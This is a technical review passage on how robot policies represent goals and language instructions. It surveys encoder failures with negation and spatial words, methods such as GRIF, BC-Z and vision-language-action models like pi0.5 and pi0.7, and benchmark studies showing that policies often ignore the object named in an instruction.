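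A text encoder may still represent the difference between two goals whose embeddings are very similar. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, but that specific activations inside the language models encoded the relation. A text encoder also gives the same sentence the same vector every time, without the camera noise that affects image goals. A policy trained on both "open the box" and "close the box" can learn to respond differently to them. It is more likely to confuse them when they are worded in ways it never trained on.

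Shared words cause confusion between instructions even without learned vectors. In *Reference Wording Shapes Retrieval of Robot Task Instructions*, Yelamanchi (2026) used 296 descriptions of 62 simulated robot tasks. One description of each task served as its reference, and a program had to match the others to the right task. In the paper's motivating example, "open box" and "grasp the lid and open the box" can describe the same action, while "close box" describes the reverse.

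The five programs compared words or sequences of letters, and none used a neural sentence encoder. The best identified 61.3% of the descriptions, averaged over 80 random choices of references. In one check, it matched "plug the charger into the mains" to the task of unplugging the charger. Adding a second reference description per task raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points. Yelamanchi doesn't report how many of the errors were opposites, so the 61.3% measures how hard it is to match instructions in general. Some instructions don't identify a single task, such as "press the light switch", which appears under both turning a lamp on and turning it off.

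### Negation, word order, and left and right

Robots that take instructions often use encoders trained on captioned images. CLIP, the best known, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A program can then score how well a camera frame matches a sentence by comparing their vectors.

CLIP handles negation badly. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) gave it an image and four descriptions to choose from. It was right 69.1% of the time when the correct description was positive, but only 6.8% of the time when the correct description was purely negative, such as "no chair". The second score is below the 25% expected from random guessing because CLIP favours descriptions that mention things in the picture, and a true statement about an absent object mentions something that isn't there. *When Negation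 Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the training data, since few captions describe what a picture doesn't contain.

Pokhrel and colleagues split the sentence without changing CLIP. For "a kitchen with no toaster", their program looks for a kitchen and lowers the score if it finds evidence of a toaster. With a version of CLIP trained on more data, this raised accuracy from 24.8% to 82.4%. The best results rely on comparing competing descriptions, but a robot normally receives one instruction. The method also checks only whether objects are present, so it can't determine whether "a fruit not in a bowl" is true by finding a bowl.

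CLIP's text embeddings also hold little information about word order. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) swapped the two objects in captions, as one might turn "the mug on the book" into "the book on the mug", and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two versions apart from CLIP's text vectors. The probe was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another test changed one word of a caption and measured how well the new word could be identified from the vector. CLIP kept 94% of the signal in a simple word count for colours, but only 19% for spatial relations.

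With left and right, it depends on how one reads the vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders on photographs of two objects. They compared each photograph with its mirror image, using a caption that fits only one of them. Once they had removed the encoders' general preference for unmirrored photographs, the captions picked the right image between 47% and 51% of the time, which is chance. But half the difference between the two image vectors,

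$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(I) - z(\text{mirrored } I)\right)$$

contains whatever mirroring reverses, and a probe could read left and right from it with 77% to 99% accuracy. The information was in the image vector, but the captions' vectors pointed in unrelated directions. A search through a million captions found a useful pair for only one of the ten encoders.

The similarity between the camera image and the instruction is therefore a bad reward for a robot told to put the mug to the left of the plate, because it hardly changes if the mug ends up on the right. A policy that processes the image vector with its own trained layers is more likely to succeed, since those layers can do what the probe did. The probe failed in cluttered scenes, but the separate vectors for the patches of an image still contained the positions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used these vectors to raise accuracy in an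 image search from about 52% to between 81% and 96%, depending on the encoder.

The failure doesn't seem inherent in this kind of training. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained small models on artificial one-dimensional images, and the models learned to tell left from right even for pairs of objects they hadn't seen together.

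### Why goals should still be similar

Similar vectors let a policy apply what it learned about one goal to another. Random codes avoid all these confusions by giving every goal a vector far from the others, but they give the policy no guidance for a new goal.

Toyoda and colleagues kept this advantage while correcting the word vectors. Their humanoid robot pulled, pushed or slid coloured cubes, slowly or fast, and each command word had a group of five synonyms, such as "pull", "drag", "tug", "yank" and "lug". They passed the pretrained word vectors through a small network and trained it on pairs of descriptions and robot actions. This training grouped words by the robot action they call for. The robot could then act correctly on synonyms that had never been paired with an action, because their original vectors were close to those of words it had trained on.

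General-purpose vectors can also reduce the training data a policy needs. In *Can Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings Alone Guide Robot Navigation?*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy on about 500 demonstrations of driving to one of five coloured balls. Its only input was the sum of an image vector and an instruction vector from a frozen SigLIP model, a relative of CLIP. It reached the right ball in 74% of trials but took 3.2 times as many steps as the expert it imitated, which received the exact positions and never failed. The same five balls appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't test the policy on new objects.

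### Goal embeddings that depend on the current state

Whether two goals should have similar embeddings can change during a task. While the mug is on the table, "mug on the top shelf" and "mug on the bottom shelf" both require the arm to reach for the mug. Once the gripper holds the mug between the shelves, the two goals require opposite movements. An encoder that receives only the goal gives each one a fixed vector for the whole attempt.

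*DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the learned goal vector of Park and colleagues and adds a correction that depends on the current state. The correction comes from cross-attention, with extra weight on the parts of the input where the state and the goal differ most. A learned gate scales the correction. The gate starts at 0.0067, a low value meant to keep the embedding close to the original vector unless a change helps.

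Over the 13 OGBench tasks without images, the average success rate rose from 41% to 55%, but the gain was uneven:

| Task | Original goal vector | State-dependent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 28 | 82 |
| Humanoid robot in a large maze | 3 | 62 |
| Arm moving one cube | 89 | 87 |
| Arm moving two cubes | 60 | 35 |
| Arm rearranging everyday objects | 72 | 59 |

Lei and colleagues attribute the pattern to how simply the remaining task can be described. In a maze, ignoring walls, the description is the offset from the robot to the goal, which takes two numbers. With two cubes, the robot also has to decide which one to move first, and no short list of differences between the current state and the goal determines that choice.

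Part of the loss on cubes comes from a normalisation step that rescales the goal vector even when the gate is shut. This erases the vector's length, which the original method uses to represent distance. Two versions without this flaw scored 43% and 42% on two cubes, better than 35% but well below 60%.

The extra weight on differences, which gave the method its name, contributed almost nothing. In the runs that compared the components in the four-legged robot's maze, success stayed at 85% without it. Removing the gate cut success to 60%. A version whose attention had only one item, and so couldn't select anything, still reached 77%.

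It is doubtful that DAGR's gain comes from a better description of the goal, because the position features of Sakib and colleagues brought a similar gain in the same maze without changing the goal vector. The gain may instead come from the second, processed version of the state that DAGR gives the policy. Access to the state also doesn't guarantee a good embedding. HIQL's encoder has that access, but training on values still left out information needed to choose the arm's actions.

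## How instructions are attached to robot behaviour

Hindsight relabelling can use any frame of a recording as the goal for the steps before it, so image goals take almost no extra work to obtain. Language goals take more work because a person or another model has to write the instructions, and most robot recordings have none. Much of the research on language goals is therefore about training policies with few written instructions.

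### Describing a recording afterwards

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, began with about seven hours of "play", in which people with no set tasks steered a simulated robot arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. Cutting the recording into overlapping windows of one to two seconds produced about ten million clips, each with its last frame as the goal image.

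Annotators watched 10,000 of these clips and, for each one, typed an answer to the question "How do I go from start to finish?" The answer, such as "open the drawer", became the clip's goal. As in Hindsight Experience Replay, the goal is assigned after the behaviour, but a person supplies it instead of the achieved-goal map.

The annotators watched a good part of everything the robot did, even though only 0.1% of the clips have a sentence. The clips overlap heavily, and ten thousand random clips of this length cover between a third and just over half of a seven-hour recording.

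### One goal space for images and sentences

Lynch and Sermanet train two encoders, one for goal images and one for sentences. Both output a vector of 32 numbers, and a single policy reads that vector without any marker of which encoder it came from. With $e_I$ and $e_L$ as the encoders, $g$ as a goal image and $\ell$ as a sentence, the imitation loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_I(g))\Big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sentences}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_L(\ell))\Big]$$

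The full version adds a second learned vector to represent the different ways of reaching the same goal. The image and sentence halves of training count equally, so training returns to each captioned clip about a thousand times as often as to an uncaptioned one. The policy learns most of its motor skill from the image half and needs the sentence half mainly to connect words to those skills. The loss trains the sentence and image vectors only to make the same policy take the right actions, without comparing them with each other.

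The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that work from camera images.

| Training data | Goal at test time | One task | Four tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 demonstrations of set tasks, with sentences | Sentence | 20 | 7 |
| Play of the same total length, plus captioned clips | Sentence | 47 | 25 |
| All the play, no sentences | Image | 66 | 53 |
| All the play, plus captioned clips | Sentence | 69 | 52 |
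| The same, with a pretrained sentence encoder | Sentence | 74 | 62 |

Sentences worked as well as goal images here, and play data was more useful than the same amount of tidy demonstrations. The language test was easy, though, since 74% of the test instructions also appeared in training. On about 15,000 instructions reworded with unfamiliar synonyms, the policy with the pretrained encoder succeeded 60% of the time, and the policy that learned its words from scratch succeeded 38% of the time. The from-scratch policy gives unfamiliar words random vectors, yet it succeeded 28% of the time in 16 languages that share no vocabulary with the training data, so some of these tasks must have been possible without understanding the instruction.

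### Matching a sentence to a change

*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of vector directly. It uses 54,000 recordings of a physical robot arm, mostly in toy kitchens, of which 7,000 are paired with a sentence. Its method, GRIF, is based on the observation that an instruction usually describes a change. A photograph of a pan in the middle of a table could be the result of moving the pan to the left or to the right, depending on where it started. GRIF's image encoder $h$ therefore receives both the first frame $s_0$ and the goal image $g$.

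Training then works like a matching game. For a sentence $\ell$ with encoder $f$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(\ell), h(s_0,g))/\tau\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\cos(f(\ell), h(s_0^i,g^i))/\tau\right)}$$

The sum runs over the correct pair of images and pairs from other recordings, $\cos$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises the closest wrong pairs. The loss also has a symmetric term for matching each pair of images to the right sentence.

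If the wrong pairs all came from other scenes, the encoders could match "put the mushroom in the pot" to the only images with a mushroom in them, regardless of what had moved. Myers and colleagues therefore drew half of each batch from recordings stored next to each other, which usually show the same scene.

Both encoders start from CLIP, which takes one image at a time. To make it accept two, Myers and colleagues copied the weights of its first layer and halved them, so that this layer initially computes

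$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W s_0 + W g\right)$$

Before further training, the encoder gives the same output if the two images are swapped, so it can't distinguish opening a drawer from closing it. It has to learn the direction of a change from the 7,000 captioned recordings.

After the matching stage, GRIF freezes both encoders and trains the policy to imitate all 54,000 recordings. In a test on 15 new instructions, it did significantly better than every alternative on eight. It put a bell pepper in a pan in eight of ten attempts, while a policy trained jointly in the style of Lynch and Sermanet succeeded once. A policy trained only on the captioned recordings failed all 15 tasks.

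GRIF failed almost completely when its encoder was given only the goal image, which strongly supports describing tasks as changes. Leaving out the uncaptioned recordings also hurt performance, mainly because the robot handled objects worse and less because it misunderstood the instruction.

A start image and a goal image can't represent everything in an instruction. Myers and colleagues give the example "pour the water slowly". Both images would look the same if the water were poured quickly.

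### A frozen sentence vector

The simplest approach uses no goal images. For *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 physical robots, about 125 hours in all. Each task had one short command, such as "place the bottle in the ceramic bowl". A fixed, pretrained sentence encoder turned the command into a vector of 512 numbers, and the policy learned to imitate the demonstrations with this vector as an additional input.

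The vector $z$ enters the policy by changing how it processes the camera image. An image network computes many grids of numbers, called channels, which respond to different visual patterns. A method called FiLM rescales and shifts each channel $F_c$ by amounts computed from the instruction:

$$F_c \;\to\; \gamma_c(z)\,F_c + \beta_c(z)$$

An instruction about a bottle can thus amplify channels that respond to bottles. GRIF's policy uses the same mechanism.

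The robot succeeded 32% of the time on average across 29 tasks for which it had no demonstrations. The paper's abstract gives 44%, but that covers only the 24 tasks where it succeeded at least once. Most of the new tasks combined familiar objects that had never appeared together. When videos of people doing the task replaced the sentence instructions, the robot succeeded on new tasks only 4% of the time.

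Jang and colleagues conclude that motor control limits the robot more than the sentence vector does. As part of their evidence, they replaced the vector with an arbitrary code for each task, and success on training tasks was about the same, at 42% with the codes and 40% with the vector. This shows only that the policy can tell the training sentences apart, which random codes also allow, as in the maze experiments of Sakib and colleagues. Jang and colleagues' observations of the robot are better evidence. With new instructions, it usually reached for the right object, then failed in the last centimetre by not closing the gripper or by narrowly missing the target.

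### Instructions as tokens

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are vision-language models, already trained on huge amounts of text and images, that are trained further on robot data. They don't compress the instruction into one vector. In the usual set-up, as *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) describes it, each training example consists of camera images, an instruction and the short sequence of actions that followed, called an action chunk, which the network learns to reproduce.

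The model splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own vector. It does the same with patches of the camera image. In every layer, each token then collects information from others through attention:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)}$$

The token being updated provides the query $q$, and each token $j$ it can attend to provides a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight $w_j$ is large when $q$ and $k_j$ match.

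VLAs differ in how they produce movement. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists RT-2 and OpenVLA among the models that adapted vision-language models to robots. Both divide each action into coarse numerical steps and output the numbers as tokens, just as a language model outputs words. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T instead attach a separate network, often called an action expert, that outputs continuous movements. It usually trains by flow matching. The program mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $u$, and the expert $v_\theta$ learns the direction from the noise to the recorded actions:

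$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(a_u, u, o, \ell) - (a - \epsilon)\|^2, \qquad a_u = u\,a + (1-u)\,\epsilon$$

At run time, the expert starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the predicted direction. Different noise can lead to different movements, so when there are two good routes, the policy doesn't have to output their average.

A more recent example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. It combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The expert plans 50 steps at a time, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before the expert plans again.

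### What a single vector loses

The encoder that Lynch and Sermanet trained from scratch loses word order because it averages the vectors of all the word pieces in a sentence. "Close the drawer then open the door" and "close the door then open the drawer" therefore get exactly the same vector, and no policy can tell them apart. Pretrained sentence encoders don't simply average words, but they must also discard some information before the robot observes the scene.

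FiLM gives the policy the same goal vector at every block of the image network, so later blocks can't recover a word that the encoder dropped. In a VLA, the individual tokens stay available, and the attention weights on them depend on the current image. The action expert can give most weight to "mug" while the gripper approaches the table, and to "left" once it holds the mug. Attention makes this possible but doesn't ensure it. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without any instructions succeeded almost as often as one trained with them, 44.6% compared with 47.8%.

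The designer also decides which tokens can attend to which others. In π0.7, the text comes after the images and can attend to them, but not vice versa. The model therefore processes a scene the same way whatever the instruction, unlike BC-Z, and combines scene and instruction in the text tokens and the action expert. *FOCAL-VLA* (2026) trains a π0.5-based policy to write out its current subtask but prevents the action expert from attending to this text. Training on the subtask text can then improve the features used for both text and actions, without giving the expert information that it wouldn't have at run time.

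### What the descriptions leave out

A person who describes a clip leaves out most of what happens in it. Lynch and Sermanet told their annotators to describe only the main actions, preferring "open the drawer" to an account of where the hand goes and how it pulls. This is sensible, because few people would give a robot the longer instruction.

But the omissions put very different behaviour under the same label. One recording labelled "peel vegetables" may be quick and clean, while another includes two dropped carrots. Ai and colleagues say that a policy trained naively on such a mixture averages the different strategies and performs worse. They add hindsight labels for the number of steps the task took, the quality of the work on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the prompt specifies a fast attempt with quality 5 and no mistakes. A version of π0.7 without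 these labels did worse on every task in the comparison.

Another approach is to describe the same recording many times. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, label the whole task, each subtask and each single movement, such as reaching for an apple or lifting it. In one of their two simulated benchmarks, a program found the single movements by checking when the gripper opened or closed and how the arm moved, which gave 27,113 segments. Each segment gets four descriptions. For moving an apple, one is "Put the apple in the bowl", and another describes the grasp, the lift and the path to the bowl. Even the longest of the four doesn't specify how hard to squeeze the apple. Policies trained on all the labels did best on both benchmarks.

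Language models can write additional labels cheaply, but they don't always preserve the meaning. Myers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase their instructions. Its variations on "put the mushroom in the metal pot" included a toadstool in an iron cauldron and a champignon in a tin pot. The paraphrases helped slightly, so some imprecision seems tolerable, at least when the scene contains no other object that fits the paraphrase better.

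### Generated images alongside the text

Some details are easier to show than to describe. Ai and colleagues give the example of how a neatly folded T-shirt looks, and note that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. π0.7 therefore accepts images of how the scene should look in the near future as well as text, whereas its predecessors took only a short description of the task.

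A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces these subgoal images, so nobody has to photograph them. It receives the current camera images and the subtask, such as "open the fridge door". For each of up to three cameras, it generates a picture of how the scene should look once the subtask is done. The system requests new pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

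Predicting the action is much easier when the policy is given a picture of the future, because it only has to work out which movement connects two images. Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples, so that the policy would also learn to work without them. They removed the subtask text from 30% of the examples that had subgoal images. They also mixed in generated images, because a policy trained only on real photographs may not handle the generator's errors.

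Subgoal images improved π0.7's success on unusual instructions, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate. The model that generates these images probably helps because it was trained on far more images and videos than any robot has recorded. But it also has to interpret the instruction, and if it shows the wrong fruit in the gripper, the policy receives a detailed image of the wrong goal.

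The idea is older than VLAs. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) trained one network to turn an instruction into an imagined goal in a learned latent space, and a second network, trained without language, to reach that goal. Among current systems, *ForeAct* (2026) also gives a VLA a generated future image together with a subtask. Other recent VLAs listed in *Towards Agentic Robots* learn during training to predict future observations as latent vectors, and don't need to generate images while the robot is working.

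### Symbols or embeddings

A symbolic system translates the sentence into a formal language that people designed. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, use the example "Avoid the red room". In linear temporal logic, which can describe how things unfold over time, this becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{red\_room}$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". A goal photograph can't express this instruction, because it shows only where the robot ends up. GRIF's two images can't either.

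The formula has an exact meaning, and people can read it. Software can check whether a model of the robot satisfies it, or even construct a controller that does. Symbolic systems may also need less training data, since the designer has supplied much of the structure. But somebody has to define every symbol in advance and connect it to the robot's sensors. "Put the mug somewhere sensible" can't be written as a formula until somebody defines "sensible", and a robot proven to avoid the red room may still enter it if the room detector is wrong.

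Any sentence can be embedded, and a policy can learn from examples what people usually mean by it. This flexibility requires more data, and the resulting policy has no guarantees and makes mistakes that are hard to explain. Cohen and colleagues find that most systems mix the two approaches. SayCan, for example, chooses from a fixed list of skills, but each skill is a neural network. Cohen and colleagues also argue that language models have made translation into formulas much easier, so the harder questions now are which formal language to use and how to connect it to the physical world.

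Exact tests can also be wrong. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, reviewed failed attempts on a benchmark of 120 tasks with programmed success tests. They attribute 44 of one model's 173 failures to a test that rejected an outcome satisfying the instruction. In LIBERO, the test depends on which side of the stove is its front, but the instructions don't specify this. They were reviewing their own system's failures, so an independent count might be lower, but the stove example is hard to dispute.

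In the AMP1 system, a general-purpose AI model receives the instruction as ordinary text, looks at the camera images, writes code and commands the arm directly, without a fixed formula or a trained robot policy. Told to put away all the tools except the hammer, AMP1 succeeded in all nine trials, while π0.5 succeeded in three and sometimes picked up the hammer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because AMP1 was also better at handling awkward objects and could recover from controller errors that ended π0.5's trials. AMP1's successful trials on this task took almost seven minutes on average, mostly spent reasoning, compared with less than two and a half minutes for π0.5.

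Kim and colleagues combine a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, which interprets the task and writes short instructions, with a fine-tuned π0.5, which carries them out. The combination succeeded in 52 of 80 trials, compared with 41 for π0.5 alone. Its successful trials took roughly half as long as those in which Astra controlled the arm itself.

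## Whether the instruction decides what the robot does

A vision-language-action model can succeed at almost every task in a benchmark without using the instruction. For example, if every recording from one kitchen shows an arm putting a mug on a shelf, and every recording from another shows an arm opening a drawer, a policy trained on them can choose the right movement just by recognising the kitchen. Its success rate would be as high with blank instructions, and nobody would notice the problem until someone asked for a different task in the first kitchen.

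### Why training may not reward using the instruction

Write $V$ for the camera's view of the scene, $L$ for the instruction and $A$ for the recorded action. However good a policy is, its imitation loss can't fall below the uncertainty about the action that its inputs leave open. This is $H(A \mid V,L)$ for a policy that uses the instruction and $H(A \mid V)$ for one that ignores it. The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action, and *LangForce* points out that it has an upper limit:

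$$H(A \mid V) - H(A \mid V,L) = I(A;L \mid V) \le H(L \mid V)$$

$H(L \mid V)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the scene is known. If each scene comes with only one instruction, this uncertainty is 0. Then $I(A;L \mid V)$, the information the instruction adds about the action, is also 0, and a policy that ignores language can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

The formula shows only that a model trained on such data can ignore the words and still predict actions just as accurately. *LangForce* goes further and concludes that the data prevent the model from learning any link between words and actions beyond what the scene provides. That conclusion is too strong, because a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model already connects the word "milk" with pictures of milk, and further training does not necessarily destroy that connection.

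In *LangForce*, a policy trained without instructions scored within about 3 percentage points of one trained with them on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. On recordings of physical robots in more varied scenes, the training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first loss is about 60% higher, so the instructions in those recordings probably add some information, although *LangForce* calls the two losses comparable.

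In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain the task remains once the scene is known, using the entropy of the training tasks given the scene. For LIBERO, this entropy is 0.88 bits, less than the one bit needed to choose between two equally likely tasks. Nearly all of it comes from LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of ten tasks, because its ten tasks share a single scene. In the other three groups (Spatial, Object and Long), the scene almost always determines the task.

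### Naming a different object in the same scene

Target replacement directly tests whether the instruction affects what the robot does. The experimenter keeps the scene and the arm's starting position the same and changes one word of the instruction, so that "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" becomes "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk is visible and within reach.

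Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this with four policies in LIBERO-Object. Two were the VLAs π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The others, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. Each of the ten scenes contained six objects, all of which the policies had seen in training. The researchers then repeated the test with the two VLAs on a physical robot, using six scenes. The table shows, in per cent, how often each policy headed for an object and how often it completed the task with that object.

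| Setting | Policy | Headed for original object | Headed for new object | Completed with original object | Completed with new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 80.8 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
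| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 3.3 |

All four policies chose the named object less than 17% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the six objects at random. They usually completed the task, but with the wrong object. On the original instructions, the same policies succeed at 98% or more of the LIBERO-Object tasks, which would normally count as excellent instruction following.

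Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found much the same with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that assigns 50 new tasks to LIBERO's scenes. They counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, even if the robot then failed the task. On the tasks that name a different object, π0.5 touched the right one 11.4% of the time, close to the 13.0% above. Over all four groups of tasks, it touched the right object 30.8% of the time, completed the requested task 13.2% of the time, and completed the training task instead 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, completed the requested task 0.4% of the time and the training task 78.6% of the time.

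To check whether the familiar object was drawing the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it from 15 of the scenes. The average success rate of three policies rose from 20% to 40%. Some of the gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from, but the result shows that the policies could often follow the instruction once the familiar object was gone.

### The new name is still in the activations

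Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to test one possible explanation, that the network loses the new word. They averaged the activations at the instruction's tokens in π0.5 and GR00T, and trained a probe on these averages to identify the object named in the current instruction. The probe was almost perfectly accurate, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on robot data.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the averaged tokens include the object's name and the network only has to avoid erasing it. The result shows that the network doesn't lose the word completely, but a probe can't show whether the network connects "milk" with the carton on the table, or whether the information affects the arm. Activation patching, which changes the activations during a run, tests that more directly.

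There are some hints about where the connection fails. In one example with π0.5, Jiang and colleagues changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The tokens for the new target still attended to the tomato sauce in the image, and the arm grasped it. They also estimated that the instruction supplies 26–28% of the information that π0.5's action expert gathers through attention on LIBERO, and about 10% on the physical robot. These shares are hard to interpret because choosing one of six objects takes very little information, so a small contribution could be enough if the policy used it.

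The clearest change came with fine-tuning. Before it, π0.5's activations for "milk" were similar across scenes. Afterwards, in the middle layers, activations for different objects in the same scene were more alike. This would be expected if fine-tuning rewarded recognising the scene, though Jiang and colleagues note that they haven't shown it causes the failures.

### When nonsense changes nothing, and when it changes everything

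Experiments that replace the instruction seem to conflict on whether the robot needs it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still followed almost the same path and grasped the salad dressing. But when Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 random English sentences in LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

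The two tests used different kinds of scenes. The salad dressing task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where each scene has one task. In LIBERO-Goal, the task in the same scene can be to put a bowl on the stove or in a drawer, so the scene alone doesn't identify the task. This table compares success rates (%) on the original task when the policy has no usable instruction.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
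|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Jiang and colleagues) | Random sentence | 66 | 65 | 79 | 12 |
| GR00T N1.7 (Jiang and colleagues) | Random sentence | 53 | 53 | 60 | 4 |
| π0.5 (Fang and colleagues) | None | 68 | 57 | 72 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | None | 83 | 98 | 85 | 10 |
| π0 (Fang and colleagues) | None | 28 | 27 | 16 | 3 |
| Model trained on images alone (*LangForce*) | None | 90 | 100 | 86 | 10 |

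With their normal instructions, nearly all of these policies score above 90% in every column. Without instructions, none scores above 12% on Goal. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score 10% there, so these results are about what one would expect from a policy that doesn't know which task it has been given. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all of LIBERO or used a checkpoint trained that way. The behavior of the same π0.5 network therefore depends on the instruction in one scene but very little in another.

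The effect of removing the instruction also depends on the model. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing, while π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) falls to 27%. Zhou and colleagues' example would be typical of OpenVLA-OFT but unusual for π0. It covers a single task, and they don't name the model or give a success rate for the nonsense strings. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor to their benchmark, cautions that such examples alone don't establish that a model has memorised its movements.

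A drop in success doesn't establish that a policy follows instructions either. The policy never trained on blank or bizarre instructions, and they can disturb its movement without conveying a goal. In LIBERO-Object, random sentences lowered π0.5's success rate by about 33 percentage points. When an ordinary sentence named another object, the arm went to that object in only 13% of trials. The policy is sensitive to language there, but the instruction mostly doesn't determine which object the arm goes to.

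Random nouns change an instruction less than random sentences do. π0.5 still succeeded 81.5% of the time on LIBERO-Goal when the nouns were random. The method may explain some of this, because the program replaced only words on a list of 45 object names. "Stove" isn't on the list, so "put the bowl on the stove" would keep its destination.

### The same goal in different words

The opposite failure occurs when two instructions mean the same thing but the robot behaves differently. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies with reworded instructions, and 15 of them lost less than 5 percentage points or improved slightly. FastWAM lost 7.5 points, and π0 lost 17.5, falling from 63.8% to 46.3%.

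This result is less reassuring than it looks, because only two of the eight test tasks came from LIBERO-Goal. In most of the others, a policy can ignore the wording and still succeed. An average drop of 5 points could therefore mean a drop of 20 points on the Goal tasks. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark, *LIBERO-Para*, as showing that paraphrases can substantially lower success in LIBERO-Goal. The two findings are compatible if wording matters mainly where the scene allows more than one task.

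π0 also lost only 2.5 points when the new wording arrived partway through the task. By then, the arm's position may already indicate which task is under way.

One remedy is to train on several wordings of each instruction. When Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on five wordings instead of one, it chose the right target 79% of the time after objects had swapped places, up from 73%. A system could also reword each request into a familiar form before the robot acts. Rewording can't fix target replacement, though, because "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" was already a familiar sentence.

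### Training in scenes where the words are necessary

If the trouble comes from scenes with only one task, the natural solution is to record several tasks in each scene. Guo and colleagues built *RoboFollow* this way, with 75 training tasks in six kinds of scene and 50 recordings per task. Its scene entropy is 3.78 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks.

This did make π0.5 depend on language. On tasks about spatial relations, it chose the right target 99% of the time with an instruction and 16% of the time with a blank one. To test what it had learned from the words, Guo and colleagues swapped the positions of objects, recombined familiar descriptions into new instructions, or did both. The table shows π0.5's *intent score* (in per cent), which measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or action, even if it then fails to complete the task.

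| Type of task | As in training | Objects swapped | New combinations of words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99 | 46 | 58 | 45 |
| Object properties | 100 | 78 | 32 | 34 |
| Path and orientation | 85 | 67 | 30 | 43 |
| Simple logic, including negation | 84 | 34 | 34 | 23 |

π0 fared worse still on spatial relations. Its score fell from 98% to 0% when the objects changed places under an unchanged instruction. It had apparently learned to associate a phrase such as "to the left of" with a fixed part of the table. A sentence can thus work as a label for a whole movement, much like the arbitrary task codes that worked for BC-Z, without the policy using what its parts mean.

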